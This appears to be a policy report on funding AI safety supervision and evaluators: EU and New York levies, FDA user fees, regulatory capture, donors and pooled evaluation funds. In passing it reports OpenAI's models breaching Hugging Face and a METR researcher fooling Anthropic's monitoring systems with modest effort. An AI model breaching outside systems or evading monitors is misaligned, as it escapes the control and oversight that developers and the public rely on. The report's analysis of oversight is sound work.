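The DSA fee will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The extra duties that come with the designation apply from January 2027, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, so OpenAI's first bill should arrive by the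 end of November 2027.

OpenAI may owe nothing, because the cap will exempt it if its accounts for 2026 show a loss. Profitable companies such as Google would then cover its share, helping to pay for the supervision of a competitor. The fee also has little to do with the dangers that AI evaluators look for. It depends on how many Europeans use ChatGPT's search feature, so a developer with a more dangerous model and fewer European users would owe nothing. The money pays for supervising things like illegal content and harm to children.

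The EU AI Act, which does cover the dangers of advanced models, has no similar annual fee. Under the act, the Commission's AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The act mentions fees for conformity assessments, which check that certain high-risk products meet its rules, but those fees fund only the checks and not general supervision of developers.

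Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office has far too few people to use these powers, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Supervision under the Digital Services Act cost about €308,000 per staff member in 2025, including contractors, software and all other costs. At that rate, 160 staff would cost about €49 million a year. The Commission already has a way to collect that much from technology companies, but it would need new legislation to do so for the AI Act.

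### New York's assessment on developers

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets safety and reporting rules for developers of the most capable models. The bill that amended it, S8828, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer these rules and funds it through pro rata assessments on large developers.

A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because profit isn't part of the test, Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, could owe money in New York in a year when an EU-style cap would have exempted it. The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded developer that hasn't yet sold much.

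The department is well suited to run such a system because assessments on the banks and insurers it supervises already pay for most of its work. In 2022 the state also gave it the power to charge cryptocurrency companies for the cost of supervising them. New York's Financial Services Law gives the head of the department wide discretion over how to divide these costs. A similar approach to AI would let the department adapt quickly when a developer grew or left the state, but developers' bills would be harder to predict than under the EU's formula.

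The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so the office has no track record yet. Its size will matter as much as its funding source. An office with five employees could check whether developers have filed their reports but could hardly test their models.

### What drug companies' fees did to the FDA

American drug companies have paid for reviews of their products since 1992. Before then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to decide whether a new drug could go on sale, which angered the companies and patients' groups. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines.

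Congress has to renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees should pay for and how fast reviews should be, then sends the deal to Congress. Each year the agency adjusts the total for inflation and workload. About a fifth comes from application fees and the rest from annual fees on drugs already on the market. In fiscal 2026, the fees were about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each product on the market. A small company can usually have the fee for its first application waived.

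Two features of this system are worth copying. The annual fees bring in money even when few companies apply. And the FDA may collect fees only if Congress itself provides a minimum level of funding for drug reviews, which makes it harder for legislators to use the fees as an excuse to cut the agency's budget.

The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The FDA now aims to review 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six. For drugs with new active ingredients, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check.

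*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that having more staff made reviews faster, and that it didn't seem to matter whether companies or taxpayers paid for the staff. The fees may therefore have helped mainly by paying for more people.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The simplest comparison shows little change. The General Accounting Office found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be chance. Counting withdrawals also leaves out problems that don't take a drug off the market, such as side effects that lead to a stronger warning on the label.

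In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched up just before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. This result depends on a handful of withdrawals, and FDA staff disputed the data. Reviewers may also have taken longest over the drugs that were hardest to judge, in which case those drugs might have caused more trouble even without a deadline.

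*The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) also found that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious side effects. But slow reviews lead to deaths when they delay drugs that work. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under PDUFA saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. That upper limit leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

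The fees probably did more good than harm, although the deadlines that came with them probably made some decisions worse. A government could charge AI developers fees to fund 50 more evaluators without promising a decision by a fixed date.

If it did set a deadline, it would have to decide what happens when the evaluators need more time. Faster reviews may also bring less benefit than they do for medicines, because a new AI model often replaces one that customers already find useful. But a delay can still cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers that pay for reviews will probably ask for deadlines in return.

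PDUFA also shows how restrictions on fee money can skew an agency's work. For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drug safety after approval. It gained reviewers for new drugs, while work outside the fee programme had to compete for ordinary funding. An AI fee that paid only for tests before release would have the same flaw, since many dangers appear when people start using a model or when a developer uses it internally.

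### Dividing $100 million among six developers

Suppose a government wants to collect $100 million a year from six developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. The table's second and third columns are assumptions, and the last three give each developer's fee in millions of dollars.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of computing power | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
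| G | $45 billion | 30% | 16.7 | 45 | 30 |
| H | $30 billion | 20% | 16.7 | 30 | 20 |
| J | $15 billion | 25% | 16.7 | 15 | 25 |
| K | $6 billion | 10% | 16.7 | 6 | 10 |
| L | $3 billion | 5% | 16.7 | 3 | 5 |
| M | $1 billion | 10% | 16.7 | 1 | 10 |

The total is 0.1% of the six developers' revenue. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, an annual rate of $32.6 billion. The whole budget would be about 0.3% of that, so it must be a smaller share of the industry's revenue.

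Under equal shares, M pays 1.7% of its revenue and G pays less than 0.04%. Under revenue shares, every developer pays 0.1%. M, which might be a developer that gives its models away, does a tenth of the computing but pays only 1% of the bill under revenue shares. Charging by computing, which is closer to risk than revenue is, raises M's share to $10 million, or 1% of its revenue, a noticeable but not crushing amount.

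A mixture could work better than any of the three. If the government collected half the budget by revenue and half by computing power, G would pay $37.5 million and M $5.5 million. The government would need to audit two numbers, but a developer would gain less from manipulating either.

### When the largest payer makes a loss or leaves

If the law exempts developers that make a loss, G might pay nothing even though it has the highest revenue. Supervising G would cost as much as before. The table shows the fees, in millions of dollars, if the other five developers have to cover its share.

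| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 20 | 54.5 | 28.6 |
| J | 20 | 27.3 | 35.7 |
| K | 20 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| L | 20 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| M | 20 | 1.8 | 14.3 |

Under revenue shares, H's bill rises from $30 million to $54.5 million because a competitor lost money. If H made a loss too, J would owe $60 million. The EU's cap would make this worse, because collecting $100 million at no more than 0.05% of profit requires the payers to have combined profits of at least $200 billion. Only very large, diversified companies earn that much, so they would pay to supervise developers that only do AI.

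The profit cap makes sense for a platform with many users and little income, such as a nonprofit encyclopedia, but it suits AI badly because developers often choose to lose money while they spend billions on chips. G can afford a fee of 0.1% of its revenue whether or not it makes a profit. A cap of, say, 1% of revenue, together with an exemption for small developers, would protect weak companies better. In the first table, this would reduce M's equal share from $16.7 million to $10 million and leave every other fee unchanged.

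A developer that leaves is a different problem, because some of the supervisor's work leaves with it. Suppose G merges with a foreign company and moves its operations abroad, saving the supervisor $10 million. The other five developers must now pay $90 million, and even with that saving, H's revenue-based share rises from $30 million to $49 million. The supervisor has already hired its staff and built its secure rooms, so it can't cut those costs quickly.

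Collecting fees a year in advance, as the EU does, gives the supervisor time to adjust. A $50 million reserve would cover G's entire $45 million share for a year. After that, the supervisor could gradually raise other developers' fees or ask taxpayers to fill the gap. The law could also require a developer that moves abroad to keep paying for as long as it sells its models in the country, which would stop companies from avoiding the fees by moving only on paper.

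### Capture

Relying on the companies it supervises for money can make a regulator more likely to serve them instead of the public, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, was funded by fees on the banks it supervised. The largest of these, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of its income, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Before Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems there over five years, but the regulator rarely forced the bank to fix them.

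The fees were probably not the only reason. The regulator's leaders also believed in cooperating with banks, and a tax-funded supervisor could have made the same mistake. But banks could choose between regulators by changing their legal form, and a regulator that lost a bank also lost that bank's fees. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. An AI developer should therefore not be able to choose its supervisor, and what it owes should not depend on the supervisor's findings.

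In the example with six developers, G provides 45% of the budget under revenue shares, about three times Washington Mutual's share. The law could cap each developer's share at 25%. G and H would then pay $25 million each, the other four would still pay $25 million between them, and taxpayers would cover the remaining $25 million. The supervisor would then keep at least three quarters of its income if it lost any one developer's fee.

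The FDA's experience points to a subtler kind of capture, in which companies help to decide what the regulator works on. Drug companies pay the same fee whether an application succeeds or fails, so they aren't buying favourable decisions. But they negotiate with the agency over its goals, and they care a great deal about speed. Congress later required the FDA to consult patients' groups and publish minutes of its meetings with the industry. That helps, although a patients' group's threat to oppose the fee would carry far less weight than the industry's.

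For AI, it would be safer to keep developers out of budget decisions. They could comment on their own provisional fees, as platforms do under the DSA, while a legislature or an independent board decided how many evaluators to hire and what they should look for. Auditors could check that the money went to supervision, to give developers some protection against waste. The supervisor's published goals should also include finding and following up on dangerous behaviour, because an agency that reports only how quickly it finishes its reviews will tend to focus on speed.

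Developers could also capture the supervisor through its staff. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, whoever pays the evaluator's salary. Barring staff from joining a supervised company for a year or two after they leave would reduce this problem, but it would also make the job less attractive to people who could earn far more elsewhere, so the supervisor might have to pay them more. If a one-year ban meant paying 150 staff an extra $50,000 each, it would add $7.5 million to the annual bill, which is less than 0.01% of the six developers' revenue.

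## Using donations

A levy or fee on developers needs a law, and the lawsuits over the EU's fee show how long disputes can continue after one passes. Donors can pay straight away. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, approved a $10 million grant 12 days after first discussing it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant was for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it.

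Donors can also back methods that nobody has yet shown to work. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped develop AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Coefficient gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without donors (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

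The third advantage is pay. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which few government offices could offer. Coefficient also encourages the groups it funds to ask for more money for salaries and computing power.

Donors can't force developers to give evaluators access. METR works inside companies only with their consent, whereas the EU AI Office has a legal right to test their models.

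### The main funders in late 2026

Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

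The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its advisers estimate how much good each extra dollar to an applicant would do, and software combines their estimates. Tallinn decides how much weight each adviser gets and can adjust the result. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.3 million in grants, including $548,000 for METR (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). JuanGarcia (2025) calculated in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* that about $29 million of the total went to AI.

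METR got its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's list of supporters also includes Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the newest of the big funders. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for jobs, communities, curing diseases and "AI resilience" (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). *Resilience in the age of AI*, by the resilience programme's head, Zaremba, reports that by June the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Evaluators will get only part of this money, because the programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as independent model testing.

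The table compares these funders, using the *AI safety funder bulletin* for Longview's figures, the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 figure and SFF's 2026 plan.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | On track for over $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed | About $350 million (rough estimate) | Donors it advises |
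| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million recommended | $20–40 million planned | Jaan Tallinn |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | Over $130 million being finalised in June | Its stake in OpenAI |

Adding up either column would be a mistake, because a commitment can cover several years, as Epoch's does, and a recommendation may never become a grant. Coefficient is still clearly much larger than the other funders, with about ten times as much as SFF in 2025.

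### Who pays for the tests that developers cite

Developers publish system cards, reports on what a new model can do and how risky it is. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (ICML 2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and developers fund some of them. Most of the other visible funding comes from a small set of donors, companies and governments.

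The mapping found that funding was significantly more concentrated than random allocation would make it. To illustrate, suppose five funders make ten grants, each equally likely to come from any of them. One funder would make six or more of the grants only about 3% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation for such a result.

That is an easy standard to meet because funders differ in size, and one with ten times the money will appear more often without anyone planning it. The result makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that concentration changes what evaluators find.

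Undisclosed funding could make an evaluator look more or less dependent on its largest donor than it is. Suppose an evaluator reports $10 million in gifts, $6 million of it from one donor, and keeps another $5 million private. That donor's share appears to be 60%, but it is actually 73% if the private money came from the same donor and 40% if none of it did. An evaluator may have ordinary reasons for keeping funding private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the kinds of information that METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality.

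The 68% figure also gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of work by an outside team. It is good evidence that developers do most of the testing they cite, but weaker evidence of how much outsiders contribute.

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR takes no payment from developers for evaluations. Apollo Research charges the companies it tests a market rate but refuses grants and investments from them. METR's rules on gifts from developers' employees have become stricter since an undated appeal in which it was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

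METR's current policy, in *Why donate?*, which dates from May 2026 or later, bans all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" matters because wealthy people often give through a charity that holds their money and follows their instructions. In March 2026 METR described a narrower policy to Transformer for *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, but said it was usually stricter in practice.

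This rule could cost METR a lot of money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued that pledge at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. By June the company was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). If the founders still owned the same share of the company, the pledge would be worth about $96 billion at that valuation.

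METR still accepts help in kind from developers, who give it "significant free tokens" that it uses for research and everyday engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew the tokens, METR could use donations to buy tokens for public models, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased ones. The risk of losing access therefore probably puts more pressure on METR than the risk of losing free tokens. A donor-funded evaluator may still have to stay on good terms with developers to keep that access.

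### Donors with a stake in the companies

A donor who owns shares in a developer gains when the public trusts that developer. If that donor also pays for outside testing, they have a conflict of interest even if they never interfere with a report. They can choose to fund evaluators who seem reasonable to people in the industry.

Some funders have documented ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company to work on its safety policy. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because an evaluator of OpenAI that took its money would depend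 on a part-owner of the company it was testing.

People disagree about whether these ties have influenced anyone. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that the company's employees share friends, information, advisers and a financial interest, so their gifts could favour the same kinds of organisation without anyone coordinating them. The post presents this as a testable prediction.

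Berger answers that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes of others in the dispute. An Anthropic employee replying to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* wrote that his shares don't affect his decisions much and that the good he can do with the money is worth the conflict. Before it was renamed Coefficient, Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to disclose relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might cause a conflict. Disclosure helps with employees' conflicts but does little about donors' conflicts.

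There is some evidence against the stronger accusations. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.6 million from an early investor in Anthropic for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. That was nearly three times what SFF recommended for METR. METR has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. It reported that one of its researchers, working inside the company in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitoring systems "with modest effort".

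We can't learn much from either example about Coefficient, or about evaluators with looser rules than METR's. To find out whether donors avoid funding critics of the industry, someone would have to compare the applications they accept with the ones they reject, and outsiders rarely see the rejections. For now, the ties justify strict rules about who may give, but they don't show that anyone has bought a favourable report.

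The conflict is also financial. Berger expects giving by newly rich AI founders and employees to reach around $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW points out that money for scrutinising AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. An evaluator that got 60% of its income from donors whose wealth was in AI shares would lose 24% of that income if those donors cut their gifts by 40% after a crash.

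### Four checks on a donor-funded body

The largest donor's share is the first thing to check. Epoch AI's *Funders* page makes this unusually easy by listing the date and amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient provided $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in listed gifts with stated amounts, or 96%. Epoch also has contracts with developers and government bodies, so this isn't Coefficient's share of its total income, but losing Coefficient would clearly be a crisis.

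How bad a crisis depends on reserves. If the largest donor leaves, a body can continue for roughly

months = reserves / (monthly spending − monthly income that remains)

Suppose an organization spends $1 million a month, takes in the same amount and holds $6 million in reserve. If its largest donor stops giving, the reserve lasts ten months if that donor provided 60% of the income, and 20 months if they provided 30%. Eighteen months seems a reasonable minimum, since getting into a government's annual budget can easily take more than a year.

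Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Accounting may explain some of the drop, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant all at once. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its savings kept it going. The remaining $6.5 million would have lasted another 27 months at that rate. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. If Redwood spent $35 million a year, the same savings would last just over two months. An organization that grows quickly on donations should therefore build up its reserves as it hires.

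Only donations already received should count as funding. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, nonprofits that had relied on grants from its charitable arm lost promised money, and some had to return money they had already received.

A funder can reduce its share of a recipient's income by offering to match other people's gifts, as SFF did with $428,000 of its $548,000 for METR. If the funder adds 50 cents for each dollar from others, the recipient has to raise $200,000 elsewhere to collect $100,000. If the funder adds three dollars, the recipient has to raise only about $33,000. A lower matching rate therefore does more to diversify income but makes the full match harder to collect.

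Disclosure is the third check. METR lists many of its supporters on its website without amounts, so readers can't work out the largest donor's share from the list. Epoch gives amounts for gifts but not for its contracts, which include work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A good standard would require recipients to disclose the amount, date and purpose of every large gift or contract, any free computing power, and whether the donor owns shares in a developer. Epoch discloses that it invests some of its own funds in AI stocks, a conflict that a list of donors wouldn't show.

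Last, donors should check that the body has a date for public money to take over, at least for work that a government would want to continue permanently. If a testing programme costs $12 million a year, donors could promise the full amount for two years, then $8 million, then $4 million, then nothing. The government would know two budgets in advance how much it had to find. Donors should also set aside enough for an orderly closure, or the government may assume that they will go on paying.

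### Whether donations delay public funding

Legislators have less reason to pay for something that donors already provide. The US spending law for fiscal 2026 allowed CAISI at most $10 million, about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Donations may have crowded out public money, or Congress may have been slow to fund AI testing for other reasons.

Britain is a counterexample. Its government was funding AISI while donors were paying for METR, and AISI also supports METR. METR earns a little from advising the European AI Office as well. In these cases donors helped build expertise that governments then chose to pay for.

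Donations could also cause delay by making public testing more expensive. Berger hopes that regulators will later hire people who trained at donor-funded groups, but he also says that government institutes struggle to keep their staff. Someone who earns nearly as much at a nonprofit as they would at a developer may be reluctant to take a civil servant's salary. A government that wants to take over the work may have to raise its pay or hire the nonprofit as a contractor.

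There is little evidence that donations seriously delay government funding, and waiting for governments would have left fewer qualified investigators for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. The more immediate danger is that donors stop giving before public money arrives. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for large-scale testing. Even after governments take over routine testing, donors could usefully keep paying for experimental methods and for outsiders who check whether the government's testers are doing their job.

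## Paying outside evaluators without compromising them

When donors pay for reviews, they cover a cost that developers create. Developers could pay instead. In the simplest arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Public companies buy their financial audits this way, and developers that pay for outside testing generally do the same. The weakness is that a critical report would hurt the reviewer's own customer.

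### How auditee-pays goes wrong

The standard example is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade how safe these were for investors, an arrangement usually called issuer-pays. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that couldn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the grades. After house prices fell, the agencies cut more than 90% of the AAA-rated subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, according to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall, so their fees don't explain every bad grade.

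Shopping for a favorable evaluator makes published reports less reliable even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model, independently of the others. A developer assigned one evaluator will receive a clean report on a flawed model 20% of the time. If it can hire all three and publish only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would remove most of this advantage.

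Evaluators that depend on a client also have a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from a contract with a developer, hopes to keep the contract for another five years, and finds a serious problem. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, reporting the problem costs the evaluator an expected $4 million. If it keeps quiet, there might be a 5% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $30 million in damages and lost business. That is an expected cost of only $1.5 million, so an evaluator that cared only about money would keep quiet.

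Other business with the same client makes this worse. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In the example, another $3 million a year in consulting profit would raise the expected cost of honesty from $4 million to $10 million.

Two changes would make it more profitable for an evaluator to report problems than to keep quiet. If someone other than the developer awards the contracts, an evaluator risks much less money by writing a critical report. And if someone re-checks enough reports to raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 20%, the expected cost of keeping quiet rises to $6 million.

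### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested both changes together in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire their own private auditors for yearly environmental audits. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories for two years.

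A lottery assigned an auditor to each of these plants. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee negotiated with the plant. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The true share, according to the re-checks, was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the problem had been their incentives, not a lack of skill.

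The plants also polluted less. The average reduction was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and most of it came from the worst polluters. Because the main changes were introduced together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the lottery, the fee or the re-checks. An AI fund that pooled the money but let developers pick their evaluators, or never re-checked the evaluators' work, couldn't count on the same results.

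The incentives should carry over to AI, because an evaluator assigned to a developer by lottery, for a fee the developer can't change, has little to gain by pleasing it. The measurements are harder to carry over. Particulates have a legal limit, and a second engineer with the same instrument should get nearly the same reading, but two teams looking for deceptive behaviour in a model might run different tests and honestly disagree. A re-check would therefore work best if the second team started from the first team's records and tried to reproduce its conclusions.

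Another option is to test whether evaluators can find a planted flaw. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would also allow bonuses for accuracy like those in Gujarat, because the organiser would know the right answer.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants, so more truthful audits gave heavy polluters a reason to clean up. An honest report on an AI model may have no such effect if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

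### Who pays under today's arrangements

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves all of this to the companies. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties and does not name the auditors or the standards they should use. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

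CNA (2026) reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the six signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so the committees may meet before any audit results are ready. The word "hire" suggests that the signatories will pay their own auditors, though the commitments the White House published include no payment terms.

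Reuters reported that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some information, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has negotiated a separate agreement with each of its four assessors.

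| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from donations | Third tier; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) at Anthropic | Anthropic | Less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not disclosed | First tier; reviews one chapter of a risk report |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment from developers | Initially covers one large training run |
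| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not disclosed; Apollo usually charges a market rate | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their evaluation partnership, according to AFP. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than the $138 million in the illustrative high-case budget for overseeing all six developers. Finding enough money may therefore be easier than getting a developer to give up control of it.

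Accenture also has a lot of other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies had formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, and that Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in a public letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they review. By that standard, Accenture shouldn't be evaluating Anthropic, however good its evaluators are.

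An evaluator that takes no fee can still have little say over what it examines. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because readers can at least see that something is missing.

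thezvi considers OpenAI's four agreements valuable, but well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. That seems fair. Short, narrow reviews by capable people will probably find real problems, but a developer that sets the terms of each review can keep evaluators away from the problems it most wants to hide.

### How a compulsory pooled fund would work

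Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would take most of these choices away from developers. The details deserve a close look because Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would gain from guaranteed income.

Companies would finance the fund through compulsory fees, paid in advance. Each company's fee would depend on how much work its models were likely to create, given their number and complexity, how often they changed and what access a review required. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, and independent auditors would check the accounts every year.

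A fund administrator would collect the fees and pay the evaluators. It would be part of the body that licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), but would have its own governance, with no say for developers or IVOs. The administrator would assign each job to an evaluator that the licensing body had judged qualified. It wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't favour evaluators whose conclusions it liked.

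The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues don't say how large each should be, so the amounts below are only an example for a fund of $100 million a year.

| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Ordinary reviews | $60 million |
| Protected reserve | Re-checks, repeat tests and incident response | $15 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants to new evaluators | $12 million |
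| Public reporting | Published summaries of findings across reviews | $3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits | $10 million |

The reserve could fund re-checks like those in Gujarat. If each review costs $5 million, the core account can pay for twelve a year and the reserve can pay to repeat three of them, or one in four. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat. But a serious incident could use up the same money, so it would be better to set aside a minimum amount for re-checks.

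To get a job, an IVO would submit a plan listing its questions, methods, price and the evidence it would need. A committee whose members served fixed terms would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could choose by rotation or competition. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't propose a replacement.

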